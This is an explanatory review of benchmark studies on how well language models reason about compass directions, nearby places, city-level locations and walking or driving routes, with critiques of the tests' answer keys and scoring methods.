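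They also made an easier set of 100 questions with ChatGPT's help, such as which way a person watching the sunset is facing. The set was meant to rely on recall, although by their count only 16 of the questions need only world knowledge. All eight models in the 2024 test got those 16 right and scored above 80% on the full set. Only one question was marked wrong for all eight models. It describes a stadium with a north-facing entrance and a VIP section on the left, and asks which direction that section is in. The answer key gives east, which is right for someone walking in. The models all answered west, which is right for someone looking out through the entrance.

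The template questions were much harder. The January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo scored highest, at 59.5%, and Gemini 1.0 Pro scored lowest, at 25%. GPT-4 Turbo did worse than GPT-3.5 Turbo, although it is newer and generally stronger, and Cohn and Blackwell had no explanation for this.

Cohn and Blackwell (2025), in *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Reason about Cardinal Directions, Revisited*, brought the number of models to 28. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from December 2024, came first with 92%. At the other end, the small open model OLMo 2 scored 16%. The road template had by far the lowest scores, and since each template makes up a sixth of the questions, the average on the other five follows from the total:

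| Model | All questions (%) | Road template (%) | Average of the other five (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, December 2024 | 92 | 55 | about 99 |
| GPT-4.5 preview, February 2025 | 83 | 0 | 100 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, January 2024 | 60 | 41 | about 63 |

By early 2025, two models could answer almost all of the lake, park and island questions correctly. The road question describes someone walking east along the south side of a road that runs east to west, and asks, "In which direction is the road?" The expected answer is north. GPT-4.5 instead named a direction along the road 91% of the time and repeated the description of the road the rest of the time.

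Cohn and Blackwell accept that the question is ambiguous but doubt that the wording explains the whole effect. They suspect that GPT-4.5 had trained on their benchmark. If it had learned the published answers, however, it should have got the road questions right as well. A consistent misreading fits its results better, because a person could also take the question to be about which way the road runs. (*Can Small Language Models Be Fine-Tuned to Reliably Reason about Cardinal Directions?* (2026), on training small models with similar puzzles, has a path template that ends with the same ambiguous question.)

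Weaker models' mistakes seem to come more from association than from reasoning. GPT-3.5 Turbo did best when the traveller was walking or hiking and worst when they were unicycling, racing or driving, although the way someone travels doesn't change where the lake is. People write about compass directions far more often in connection with hikers than with unicyclists, which may explain some of this difference. It wouldn't explain why Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 83% right when the answer was south-east and only 61% when it was north, although the steps are identical.

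### Reversing a direction

A reversed answer is the most harmful kind for a traveller because it sends them the opposite way. On the lake question, the reversed answer is "east", which a model might give perhaps because the question mentions an east shore. In 2024, GPT-4 Turbo answered "east" 212 times when the right answer was "west", and never made the opposite mistake. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave "north" for "south" 138 times and "south" for "north" only ten times. If the models confused opposites at random, they would make both mistakes about equally often. In the 2025 test, reversal was still the most common error for five models, including the reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini.

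Newer models rarely get directions backwards when the question is stated formally. For QSTRBench, published in May 2026, Cohn and Blackwell gave models the definitions of a set of compass relations and asked questions such as "If x is north-east of y, where is y from x?" The model answered every one of these compass questions correctly in 30 of the 33 runs they compare. They suspect that pairs of opposite directions are common in training text, so a perfect score may require only memory.

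Combining two directions requires more thought. Suppose a café is north-east of the station, and the station is north-west of the museum. The café must be farther north than the museum, because the station is too and the café is farther north still. But the café is east of the station, which is west of the museum, so without distances we can't tell how far east or west the café is from the museum. It could be north-west, north or north-east of the museum, and QSTRBench counts an answer as right only if it lists all three.

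GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025, answered every question about the compass system correctly. Four older or smaller models, including GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, failed on the simplest kind of question, in which x is north of y and y is north of z.

Only GPT-5.2 got everything right in a similar system that numbers its eight directions from 0 to 7 instead of naming them, and it did so only when set to reason at length. Cohn and Blackwell take this as a sign that models don't transfer their abilities from one notation to another. Travellers use compass words, so the results with those words matter more for everyday questions.

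These results show that the leading models of 2025 could reverse and combine compass directions without mistakes when they had the facts and time to reason. If they still misjudge the direction between two cities, they have probably recalled the wrong positions or answered without using the positions they know.

### Places that people seldom write about

The cities in these tests are famous, so a model may have read the answer somewhere. Abayomi-Alli, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *GeoBenchmark*, made this much less likely by using 809 wards, the districts that elect local councillors, from the metropolitan areas of the United Kingdom. They took the boundaries from YAGO2geo, a database that links facts about places to their exact shapes. For each pair of wards, they computed the bearing between the centres and classed it as north, east, south or west, each covering 90 degrees. A typical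 question is whether Dodworth is east of Stockbridge.

The study covered only two small models, Llama 3.1 8B from 2024 and Mistral 7B. On yes-or-no questions involving direction, where guessing scores 50%, Llama got 52% right and Mistral 53%. Both got about 54% right on distance questions. They scored highest on questions about whether one area borders or contains another, where Llama got 61% and Mistral 58%. Llama also answered "no" to three-quarters of the questions, although half the correct answers were "yes".

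Small models like these apparently haven't learned usable positions for the wards, or statements about them that they could repeat. This result may not apply to the leading models of late 2026, which are far larger.

GeoBenchmark also combines relations, for example by asking for a ward that is north of one place, within another and far from a third. In the detailed results, Llama and Mistral did no worse when they had to combine facts. With three options to choose from, Llama's score rose from 41% on single relations to 55% on two and 61% on three, and Mistral's rose from 38% to 46% and 52%. On yes-or-no questions, both stayed near 55%. The abstract reports accuracy below 35% on three-part questions, which suggests a drop that these results don't show.

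The rise probably comes from how the wrong options were chosen. As Abayomi-Alli and colleagues describe it, a "hard" wrong option for a single relation is another ward that stands in the same relation to the same place. If the question is which ward is east of Stockbridge, the "wrong" option is also east of Stockbridge and therefore also correct. A model with perfect knowledge would have to pick between two right answers and score about 50%. The wrong options for the longer questions often met only some of the conditions, which made them easier to reject. The multiple-choice scores are therefore weak evidence of whether combining relations is hard.

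A model may also mistake a little-known place for another with the same name. Truong and colleagues describe a model that took "Rye" to be the English town when the question was about Rye in Australia. Any direction it worked out from the English town would be wrong, even if its reasoning was sound. Adding the region or country to the name is an easy precaution.

### Missing by one sector

A model can also choose the sector next to the correct one, and most of the wrong answers about American cities were of this kind. For example, the models nearly always placed Toronto east of Portland and went wrong only on whether it was also slightly north or slightly south.

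How accurately a model has to know the positions depends on the distance between the places. Suppose they are d kilometres apart and the true bearing is an angle θ from the nearest sector boundary. The smallest error in one place's position that can push the answer into the next sector is

d × sin θ.

With eight sectors, θ is at most 22.5 degrees, so the margin is never more than 0.38 times the distance. For two landmarks one kilometre apart, the margin is at most 380 metres. If the bearing is equally likely to fall anywhere in the sector, the margin is under 200 metres half the time. Between cities 500 kilometres apart, the same calculation allows errors of up to 190 kilometres.

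This failure is therefore likely to last longest between landmarks in the same neighbourhood. Without tools, even the late-2026 models that Choudhary and colleagues tested misplaced locations by hundreds of metres or more. Errors of that size don't matter for the direction from San Diego to Reno, but they could easily change the direction from a hotel to a station ten minutes' walk away. Careful reasoning would not correct them, because the coordinates it starts from are wrong.

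The actual error rate could be lower than these figures suggest. The error in a direction depends on the difference between the two landmarks' position errors, so a model that placed a whole district 500 metres too far east would still get the directions within it right. Testing this requires asking models for the direction itself, because yes-or-no questions like STARK's would often miss an error of one sector.

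## What is near a landmark, and how finely models know a place

A model can give the correct direction from a hotel to a station even if its positions for both are slightly wrong. But to determine whether a pharmacy is near the hotel, it needs information about what else is in the neighbourhood, including small businesses that few people write about and that may have closed since the model was trained.

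A "no" takes a complete list, and a little arithmetic shows how much the gaps in it matter. Suppose that a circle around the landmark contains λ facilities on average, scattered at random, and that a model knows of a share c of them. If it answers no whenever it knows of none inside the circle, the share of those answers that are right is

e^(−(1 − c)λ).

If an area has one hospital per ten square kilometres and a model knows of half of them, the model would be right only 53% of the time when it says there is no hospital within two kilometres. At 200 metres it would be right more than 99% of the time, mostly because hospitals are rare. But if there are 20 cafés per square kilometre and the model knows of half, only 28% of its "no" answers at 200 metres would be right.

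A landmark's fame may also bias a model towards "yes", because hotels and guidebooks often describe famous landmarks as close to everything. This is a guess about the training text, though, and on Abayomi-Alli and colleagues' questions about British wards, which are not famous, Llama 3.1 8B leaned towards "no".

### A police station near Central Park

Quan and colleagues give the example of a police station within 500 metres of Central Park. The park has its own station. Central Park Conservancy's *Central Park Police Precinct* places it in a former stable on the 86th Street Transverse Road, and *safety tips*, a page for park visitors, places it in the middle of that road, just south of the Reservoir. The park runs from 59th Street to 110th, so its centre is level with about 85th Street, close to the station. The station is therefore within 500 metres whether one measures from the park's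 centre or its edge.

Without that one building, the two readings disagree. The Sergeants Benevolent Association, a police union, lists the addresses of the neighbouring stations, and the street grid gives rough distances:

| Station | From the park's centre | From the park's edge |
|---|---|---|
| Central Park Precinct | Under 200 m | Inside the park, about 400 m from the boundary |
| 20th Precinct, West 82nd Street | Over 700 m | About 300 m |
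| 19th Precinct, East 67th Street | Over 1.5 km | About 500 m |

If the map omitted the station inside the park, or if the questioner meant only stations outside it, the answer would depend on where the distance is measured from. The 20th Precinct is within the limit from the park's edge but not from its centre. The 19th is too close to the limit to judge without exact coordinates.

"From the edge" is ambiguous too. Mapping software normally treats a park as an area, so anything inside it is at distance zero. Measuring to the boundary line instead puts the park's own station about 400 metres away. With a 300-metre limit, the answer would be yes if distance is measured to the area or the centre, and no if it is measured to the boundary line. A model can't determine which measure a tester used, and someone who knows only that the park is in the middle of Manhattan would probably guess "yes"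 anyway.

### Naming what is nearby

In *GS-QA*, Saeedan, Rashid and colleagues (2026) asked three models which place of a given kind was nearest to landmarks across the United States, such as the nearest restaurant to a university in Anchorage. They scored each answer by the words it shared with the correct name, from 0 for none to 1 for a perfect match. In a second condition, the model wrote a query for a database of OpenStreetMap records and answered from the result.

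| Model | From memory | With the database |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o | 0.11 | 0.65 |
| Ministral 3 (14 billion parameters) | 0.10 | 0.31 |

A program that gave random answers scored 0.09, so two of the models had almost no useful knowledge. The database scores are slightly inflated because they exclude questions that a model didn't attempt, and Claude with the database skipped about a third of the questions that asked for a name.

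Counting places correctly requires a complete list of them, as does answering "no" when asked whether there are any. When asked how many places of some kind lay within a given distance, Claude was off by an average of 72% from memory and 31% with the database, with each error capped at 100%. Saeedan and colleagues left out all questions with an empty answer, so they didn't test "no" answers.

They also asked ChatGPT for four-star hotels within 50 kilometres of their university in Riverside, California, in the direction of Los Angeles airport. It named popular hotels in and around Riverside. It gave the same answer when they replaced the airport with Las Vegas, which lies in the opposite direction.

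Newer models still invent places. *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities* (Chen, Weng and Moro, 2026) asked five models for ten restaurants within five kilometres of the centre of each of 304 neighbourhoods in five American cities, and repeated every request for 320 imaginary users. On average, 31.1% of the distinct names matched no restaurant in the study's reference list. The rate was 24.3% for GPT-6 Luna and 23.5% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, compared with 35.2% for GPT-4o mini and 31.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Unmatched names were more common in neighbourhoods with fewer visitors and fewer online reviews.

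The models also never mentioned 94.2% of the real restaurants, but this alone doesn't show that they don't know them, because 320 lists of ten can hold at most 3,200 names and many of the lists overlap. Chen and colleagues therefore ran a second test with 100 real restaurants listed in the prompt to choose from. The models stopped inventing restaurants, but on average a model still never picked 41.5% of the real ones. All five models passed over 18.8% of them, compared with the 2% expected if the models had chosen independently. The number of Yelp reviews predicted which restaurants the models picked far better than the ratings did, so the models still favour well-known places even when the prompt gives them the facts.

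Web search helped only a little. It significantly reduced GPT-6 Luna's inventions in only two of the five cities, and in three cities the share of restaurants it never mentioned went up. *MAP* (2026), which tested how well models find places with particular accessibility features, also found mixed results. With search, the proprietary models gave more answers that were both useful and safe, though these still made up less than a quarter of the total. Most of those models also gave more answers that contradicted known facts about a place, which may be worse for a wheelchair user than no answer.

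### From the country down to the city

GPSBench, which Truong and colleagues published in February 2026, measures how precisely models know the world at the scale of cities. It has 57,800 questions, 3,400 for each of its 17 tasks, and draws on 18,196 places. The researchers tested 14 models, most of them from 2025, without giving them tools or telling them to reason step by step. The models could still show their working, but the researchers turned built-in reasoning down or off for most of them.

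In the place-association task, the model gets a pair of coordinates and has to name the city. These are some of the percentages correct at three levels of detail:

| Model | City | Province or state | Country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.0 | 72.9 | 96.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 16.8 | 61.7 | 85.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 12.9 | 61.2 | 81.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6 | 48.9 | 86.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.0 | 26.4 | 59.4 |

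(Another table in the paper swaps the city scores of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini, which got 2.5% by this version.)

Gemini had the highest score, 23.0%, and the average was 7.3%. When a model missed the city, it still named the right country four times in five. The usual mistake was to name a bigger place nearby. Given the coordinates of Emure-Ekiti in Nigeria, GPT-4.1 answered Akure, a state capital. For Villanueva in Colombia, it answered Maicao, 50 kilometres away.

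The marking was strict because the answer key treats each city as a single point. One question gives coordinates in Canidelo, a Portuguese suburb about five kilometres from the centre of Porto, and a model that answered "Porto" would get no credit. The city scores therefore understate what the models know, but an error of 50 kilometres is too large to be explained by strict marking.

Coarse knowledge is enough for some tasks. The average score was 99.5% when models had to choose which of four towns with the same name, in different countries or regions, was at the given coordinates.

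When Truong and colleagues shifted the points at random, typically by a kilometre or less, average city accuracy stayed between about 6% and 9%, and country accuracy between 79% and 82%. They conclude that the models rely on general geographic knowledge, not memorised coordinates. But a model could be comparing each point with roughly remembered coordinates of towns, since a shift of one kilometre seldom changes which town is nearest. City accuracy of about 7% also could not have fallen much.

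Their other check is more convincing. They gave the models a city's name and latitude and asked for its longitude, or the reverse, and accepted answers within 0.1 degrees, which is at most about 11 kilometres. The average score was 8.3% and the best was 12.4%, far too low for models that had memorised GeoNames, the source of the questions. Here too, a model can confuse a place with a more famous one of the same name. One question gives San Diego's latitude as 10.3 degrees, so it can't be the city in California.

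In GPSBench's proximity task, a model must pick which of four cities is closest to a fifth, with all of them at least 100 kilometres apart. The sample question supplies every city's coordinates, so the task is mostly calculation and has little to do with amenities. GPT-5-mini scored 89.6%, and the average was 59.3%. Mistral Small scored 0.6%, far below the 25% expected from guessing, probably because it answered in the wrong format.

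### Knowing places and calculating with them

GPT-5.1 got 99.9% of distances and 99.9% of bearings right when it had the coordinates, but it could name only about one city in eight. By contrast, 12 of the 14 models did better on the eight tasks that require geographic knowledge (average 67.7%) than on the nine that require only calculation (average 57.8%). Models had particular trouble with long calculations. GPT-4.1, for example, named the right formula for the area of a polygon in Australia but gave an answer of 2.2 million square kilometres instead of about 372,000.

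Knowledge and calculation are partly separate abilities, but the average scores don't measure either one reliably. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model at naming cities, scored 21.5% on sorting cities by continent, while the much smaller Qwen3-8B scored 96.5%. Gemini's low score is probably due to format more than to a lack of knowledge.

The answer key for directions is also doubtful. One sample question gives a point in East Africa and another in Portugal and asks whether the second is north, south, east or west of the first. Truong and colleagues' formula gives a bearing of 321 degrees, which is closer to north than to west, but the key has "west". This may be why GPT-4.1 scored 97.5% on calculating bearings and only 47.5% on choosing a direction from coordinates.

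Truong and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B on 34,680 of the questions and tested it on others. Its average score rose from 53.1% to 57.4% on the calculation tasks but fell from 52.3% to 50.7% on the knowledge tasks. Its score for calculating polygon areas rose from 0% to 25.9%, while its score for telling apart towns with the same name fell from 99.7% to 82.6%. They conclude that a model can learn to handle coordinates but may lose geographic knowledge as it does.

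The results for individual tasks are more mixed. The largest gain, from 8.1% to 64.6%, was on spotting the odd city out, which counts as a knowledge task, while accuracy on bearings fell. Proximity fell to 15.4% and directions between named cities to 22.9%, both below the 25% expected from guessing. The model may have forgotten geography, learned a bad answering habit, or both. This was one training run on one model, so it suggests there is a risk but can't show how large it is.

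### What models know about a county

Models' knowledge of local facts is about as uneven as their knowledge of locations. For *LOCALBENCH*, Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker (2026) wrote 14,782 questions about 526 US counties, using census figures, local news and local Reddit forums. One is about the year a research programme began monitoring Sperry Glacier in Glacier National Park. They tested 11 models, all from 2024 or 2025, but count 13 because they tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both with and without web search.

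| Model | Questions answered in words (% right) | Questions answered with a number (% right) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5 | 12.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 56.8 | 12.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 47.0 | 6.2 |
| GPT-4.1 with search | 35.6 | 15.5 |

The best scores were 56.8% on questions answered in words and 15.5% on those answered with a number. The second score is better than it sounds, because an answer had to be within 2% of the true value, and few residents could state their county's median household income that exactly.

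Gao and colleagues report that search raised Gemini's accuracy by 13.6 percentage points and lowered GPT-4.1's by 11.4. The Gemini figure compares Gemini 2.5 Pro with search to the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash without it, and the gain over Pro without search is only 4.3 points. GPT-4.1's accuracy did fall, but only on questions answered in words. Search more than doubled its score on questions answered with numbers. GPT-4.1 answered every question in words without search, but left 7.1% of them unanswered with it. Even if it would have answered all of those correctly, wrong answers would still account for about four points of the loss.

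The larger Qwen3 models, from 14 billion to 235 billion parameters, all scored between 27% and 28% on questions in words. Gao and colleagues attribute this lack of improvement with size to the design of current models. A simpler explanation is that very few pages mention facts such as when monitoring of Sperry Glacier began, and a larger model can't learn facts missing from its training text.

### Some regions fare worse than others

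In GPSBench, models named the right city for 14.7% of coordinates in North America and 11.0% in Western Europe, but only 4.5% in Africa, 3.8% in East Asia and 2.6% in South Asia. Scores for distance calculations varied much less by region, from 74.6% in Oceania to 83.3%. Truong and colleagues infer that the bias comes from what the models know about places rather than how they calculate.

That seems right, though some of the gap may come from the test. Towns in South Asia are often close together, so the correct one is easier to confuse with its neighbours, and the answer key accepts only a few spellings of each name.

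The broader claim of regional bias is weaker. Truong and colleagues report average scores on the knowledge tasks of 75.8% for North America and 59.6% for East Asia, a gap of 16 points. Weighting their eight published task scores equally gives 67% and 63%, a gap of about four points. The larger gap may reflect a different mix of questions in each region. North America scored lower than Africa on directions between named cities.

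Truong and colleagues cite two earlier studies, both from 2024, that found similar patterns in other kinds of knowledge. *Large Language Models Are Geographically Biased*, by Manvi and colleagues, found systematic biases against poorer regions. On WorldBench, which tests models on national statistics, error rates were 1.5 times as high for sub-Saharan Africa as for North America.

Bias can also appear between areas within a region, and it doesn't always favor wealthier ones. In the five cities Chen and colleagues studied, models invented more restaurants in areas where fewer residents had degrees. After adjusting for education and other differences, the models also invented more in areas with higher incomes. Chen and colleagues suggest that wealthy areas may have more small restaurants that locals know well and seldom review online.

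### Gaps in the model and gaps in the map

A name that isn't on the map may be invented, or the map may be incomplete. Even commercial maps have gaps. *VIR-Bench* (2025), a test based on travel videos, tells its video labellers what to do when a rural shop isn't on Google Maps, and when a closed place is still listed there.

Saeedan and colleagues' database has 267,612 points of interest for the United States, which is fewer than the country's restaurants alone, so many places are missing. Some hospitals may be missing too, because the database stores only points and volunteers often draw hospitals as building outlines. A model could therefore correctly name the nearest café and get no credit because the café isn't in the database.

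The formula for an incomplete memory also applies to an incomplete map. If a map shows 80% of the cafés in an area with 20 per square kilometre, only about 60% of the "no" answers based on it at 200 metres are right. For hospitals at the same distance, nearly all the "no" answers are right. Gaps in the map therefore make "no" answers least reliable for common amenities.

Chen and colleagues' main restaurant list dated from 2024, so a restaurant that had opened since would have counted as an invention. To check their results, they repeated the matching with Yelp listings from 2026, and the invention rates for each neighbourhood had a correlation of 0.986 with the originals. This is good evidence that the same neighbourhoods have the highest rates whichever list is used. It doesn't show that the overall rate is right, because the correlation would still be perfect if the newer list had halved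 the rate everywhere.

A second map can confirm a real restaurant that the first one lacks, but it is less useful for checking a model's answer that a place doesn't exist, since both maps may miss the same places. People also tend to write less about the areas they map less. If a local clinic in such an area is missing from both the model's training text and the map, the test will count the model's wrong answer of "no clinic" as correct.

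## Routes and the time they take

Someone who knows where a hotel and a station are may still have no idea how to walk from one to the other. That depends on which streets meet, and the time it takes depends on how long the streets are and how fast people move along them. Questions about routes draw on four abilities, and a model may have some of them without the others:

| Ability | Facts needed beyond the question |
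|---|---|
| Recognising what a given route passes | The course of each street and the places along it |
| Reversing a given route | None, if the directions are exact |
| Producing directions | Where the destination is and which streets meet |
| Estimating how long a trip takes | Road distance, speed and delays |

### What a route passes

To judge whether a route passes a museum, a model has to work out the route's path and how close it comes to the museum. STARK's questions of this kind are weak evidence that a model can do this, because it can answer the published example by searching the directions for a name. Two tests of other abilities are a little more informative.

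Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *TurnBack*, asked 11 models to write walking directions that included what a walker would see along the way. They checked answers by hand, but don't say how many. The models tended to leave out the sights, and the check found no correct examples. The models may have lacked the knowledge or copied the style of the directions in the prompt, which mention no landmarks in the published example.

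In *Can LLMs plan paths in the real world?*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4, Gemini and Mistral 7B for walking directions around George Mason University in Virginia, using landmarks instead of street signs, and then walked the routes. Seven of the nine sets of directions included at least one landmark that didn't exist or didn't look as described. On the easiest walk, where students normally make two turns, GPT-4 gave eight and sent the walker round a pond and over a bridge. The models are old and the test covered only one campus, but the failure matters because invented landmarks make a bad route sound as if it came from someone who had walked it.

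### Reversing a route

Suppose someone walks north for 300 metres, turns left and walks 200 metres, then turns right and walks 400 metres. They end up 700 metres north and 200 metres west of the start, facing north. To get back:

1. Turn round, so that the first heading is south.
2. Take the distances in reverse order: 400, 200, 300.
3. Take the turns in reverse order and swap left and right. The outward turns were left, then right. In reverse order they are right, then left, and swapping them gives left, then right.

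The return is therefore south for 400 metres, left for 200 and right for 300. Swapping left and right works for any angle. If two successive legs have headings h₁ and h₂, the turn between them is h₂ − h₁. On the way back the headings are h₂ + 180° and then h₁ + 180°, so the turn is h₁ − h₂, the same angle in the opposite direction.

Someone who swaps left and right but keeps the original order would walk south for 300 metres, right for 200 and left for 400. This takes them 200 metres further west instead of back east, so they finish 400 metres west of the start. Someone who reverses the order but forgets to swap left and right finishes in the same wrong place, so you can't always tell from the end point which mistake a model made.

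Reversing written directions line by line causes further errors. A line such as "turn left, continue for 200 metres" pairs a turn with the distance that follows it. On the way back, the walker covers the 200 metres before reaching that turn, so the reversed list pairs turns with the wrong distances. It also puts the only compass heading at the end, when the walker needs one at the start.

### The TurnBack test

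Luo and colleagues presented TurnBack at EMNLP, a language-processing conference, in November 2025. It has 36,000 walking routes, 3,000 from each of 12 cities on six continents, including Toronto, Munich, Tokyo and Cape Town. For each route, the team picked a random start around the city centre and a random destination within a set distance. OpenRouteService, a routing engine that uses OpenStreetMap, supplied the path and the directions.

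Easy routes average 925 metres and 4.6 turns, medium routes 1,598 metres and 7.8 turns, and hard routes 2,032 metres and 13.2 turns. (The published difficulty formula uses only the number of turns per metre. That can't be what separates easy from medium, since both average about five turns per kilometre.)

The models received the outward directions and wrote directions back. A program called PathBuilder then turned their words into a path:

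1. It converts each sentence into a command to turn or to move.
2. It keeps track of a position and a heading. A turn changes the heading, and a move changes the position.
3. It joins the recorded positions with a routing engine, so that the path follows real streets.

An answer counts as a return if the path ends within 20 metres of the original start. Luo and colleagues tested each route six times. These are the percentages that returned:

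| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.46 | 7.63 | 0.57 |
| o3 | 12.25 | 5.16 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11.93 | 5.12 | 0.37 |
| o1 | 9.47 | 3.68 | 0.26 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 9.42 | 4.09 | 0.18 |
| Claude 3.7 | 9.05 | 3.92 | 0.61 |
| DeepSeek | 7.63 | 1.79 | 0.87 |
| Claude 3.5 | 7.33 | 3.18 | 0.83 |
| Grok | 6.72 | 2.96 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 6.34 | 2.93 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.06 | 1.82 | 0.49 |

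Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on easy routes, and no model reached 1% on hard ones. The paper's text gives 11.9% as the top score on easy routes, but its results for o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are higher. The newest of these models date from the first half of 2025. The paper gives no human score for comparison.

### How much of the error comes from PathBuilder?

Luo and colleagues tested the program on 6,000 routes in each of three cities, counting a route as rebuilt if it was at least 85% similar to the original in length, shape and position. The program rebuilt 96% of the routes in Toronto, 94% in Munich and 90% in Tokyo. It therefore failed on 4% to 10% of correct directions, which is too few to explain why 85% or more of the models' answers failed.

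PathBuilder's share of the error may still be larger than those figures suggest. A path can be 85% similar to the right one and end more than 20 metres from its goal. The directions in the check also used standard wording, and models' wording is less predictable. Even standard directions can be vague. In OpenRouteService's, a "slight" turn can be anything from 11 to 44 degrees. If PathBuilder assumed the middle of that range and the real turn was at one end, a 100-metre walk after the turn would end about 29 metres from the right spot, unless the street map corrected it. PathBuilder also can't handle roundabouts and does badly in dense networks of footpaths, such as those around a German railway station.

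A more direct check would be to give PathBuilder the routing engine's own directions for the return trip and count how many paths end within 20 metres of the start. That count would be the highest score we could expect from a perfect model. Luo and colleagues don't report this check.

### An instruction against the right method

The prompt is a bigger problem because it could steer models away from the correct method, which is to reverse the route carefully. Luo and colleagues had noticed that models tend to flip direction words without working out where the walker is, so they told the models not to use "simple inversion" and to create logical return directions instead of merely reversing the steps. But TurnBack defines the best return as the original route walked backwards, so a model that obeyed by looking for another way back could lose marks.

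Luo and colleagues report that better prompts helped only marginally, but the example they give is repeating that the first step must have a compass heading. They don't report results without the ban on inversion, so the low scores may partly reflect models following that instruction.

The first heading of the return route is hard to work out because a model has to add up all the turns on the way out, and a turn such as "slight right" has no exact angle. Luo and colleagues attribute 4% to 16% of failures to a missing or unusable first step. One published route in Toronto has 14 steps in about 760 metres, including two moves of just over two metres, with only one street named. A careful person with only that list could easily be wrong about which way they were facing at the end.

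When Luo and colleagues gave GPT-4o a picture of the local street map along with 200 easy routes in Toronto, its return rate rose from 6.4% to 43.7%. They don't know why the picture helped, since the model might have reasoned about the layout or read the answer off the image. Either way, much of GPT-4o's earlier failure came from a lack of information about the streets.

GPT-4o also made obvious mistakes in its working. Told to go 100 metres west, then turn right and go 300 metres, it put the end point to the south-west instead of the north-west. Luo and colleagues asked it for the rough direction from start to finish on 300 routes, and it was wrong on 32% of the easy ones, 56% of the medium ones and 85% of the hard ones. It got the general direction right on about two-thirds of the easy routes but returned from only about one in sixteen, as one might expect with a 20-metre limit.

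Luo and colleagues also sorted the failures of four models into types, with some routes counted under more than one type. In 63% of the failures, the model didn't track its position correctly, and in 47% it gave inconsistent answers to the same question. In 21% it flipped words without working out the geometry, and 12% contained directions that nobody could follow.

The models gave the direction words in their answers a probability of around 90%, which Luo and colleagues rightly take as a sign of overconfidence. But the gap between confidence and accuracy is smaller than it looks, because a route needs every turn to be correct. If GPT-4o's average probability of 89.5% on hard routes were accurate and the turns were independent, it would get all 13 turns right about 23% of the time. The same calculation gives about 70% for easy routes. Its actual return rates were 0.2% on hard routes and 6%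 on easy ones.

Luo and colleagues conclude that the poor results come from the design of language models. Models split a coordinate such as 52.5167 into several tokens, which obscures how close it is to 52.5168. Training also penalises a wrong token equally whether the resulting number is slightly or wildly off. These are reasonable possible explanations, but TurnBack doesn't test them. GPT-4o did nearly seven times as well when given a map, with no change to its design, and GPT-5.1's almost perfect bearings in GPSBench show that a language model can calculate with coordinates.

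Even a perfectly reversed route is mainly useful for walking, because a driver going back the same way may meet one-way streets, banned turns and motorway junctions with no ramp in that direction.

### Producing directions

A model reversing a route starts from a correct one, but to produce directions from memory, it has to know where the destination is and which roads connect.

Chen and colleagues asked their three models for driving directions from a car park at George Mason University to a baseball stadium in Washington, a paintball centre and a distant state park. They compared the answers with routes from Waze, a navigation app. The models often listed two roads one after the other that don't meet, so the researchers measured the shortest drive needed to fill each gap. These are the total gaps, converted to kilometres:

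| Destination and length of Waze's route | GPT-4 | Gemini | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stadium, 34 km | 17 | 26 | 5 |
| Paintball centre, 49 km | 7 | 45* | 134* |
| State park, 469 km | 36* | 261* | 449* |

(* The directions didn't end at the destination.)

In one case, Gemini's directions went straight from University Drive to Route 28, although the two are 14 kilometres apart by road. Mistral's directions led to a nonexistent address in a town about 80 kilometres from the paintball centre, apparently because the road had a similar name. The models' routes also left motorways at the wrong exit and joined them in the wrong direction. None of the responses warned the user that the model had no map to work from.

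Chen and colleagues argue for smaller, specialised models, partly because Mistral, by far the smallest of the three, did best on the stadium trip. With only one trip of each kind, that could easily be luck, and Mistral's gaps were the largest on the other two trips. They also say that every model made major errors on every path, but their results list none for Gemini on one of the campus walks. The study mainly records how directions went wrong in 2024, and its results shouldn't be applied to the models of late 2026.

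A language model may have trouble locating the destination, even before it plans a route. In a small quiz that accompanied TurnBack, every model correctly answered all the questions about famous landmarks, such as where the Eiffel Tower is. But the best model correctly answered only 6% (about two out of 30) of the questions about addresses and coordinates, one of which asked for the coordinates of 317 Dundas Street West in Toronto.

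Models do much better when the prompt includes the road network. Truong, Lau and Qi (2025), in *Understanding the Geospatial Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs*, removed parts of more than 4,000 real journeys recorded by GPS and had models fill them in. The models produced valid paths without a navigation tool and did better than programs designed for the task, although their performance varied with the region and the means of transport. Filling a gap in a journey is easier than planning one from scratch, because the rest of the recording shows where the traveller was going. Still, the results suggest that language models can follow a road network when they are given one, and that lacking one was a major reason for the broken directions of 2024.

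### How long a trip takes

A travel time has three parts:

travel time = road distance / average speed + delays

Suppose a driver has 30 minutes to reach a place 10 kilometres away in a straight line. A model estimates 12 kilometres by road at 30 km/h, which takes 24 minutes, and allows four minutes for parking and the walk from the car. The total is 28 minutes, so it answers yes. An error in any of the three parts can make that answer wrong:

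| What is actually true | Distance | Speed | Delays | Total | In time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The estimate is right | 12 km | 30 km/h | 4 min | 28 min | Yes |
| The road is less direct | 14 km | 30 km/h | 4 min | 32 min | No |
| Traffic is slower | 12 km | 25 km/h | 4 min | 33 min | No |
| Parking takes longer | 12 km | 30 km/h | 8 min | 32 min | No |

The first error is easy to make because it is the difference between a road 20% longer than the straight line and one 40% longer, and both are common in cities. Whether an error changes the answer depends on its size compared with the time to spare. With two minutes to spare, an underestimate of more than about 7% changes the answer, but a very rough estimate is enough when there is an hour to spare.

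Averaging speeds is another easy mistake. A driver who covers half the distance at 20 km/h and half at 60 km/h averages 30 km/h, not 40, because the slow half takes three times as long. On the 12-kilometre trip, using 40 km/h would underestimate the driving time by six minutes.

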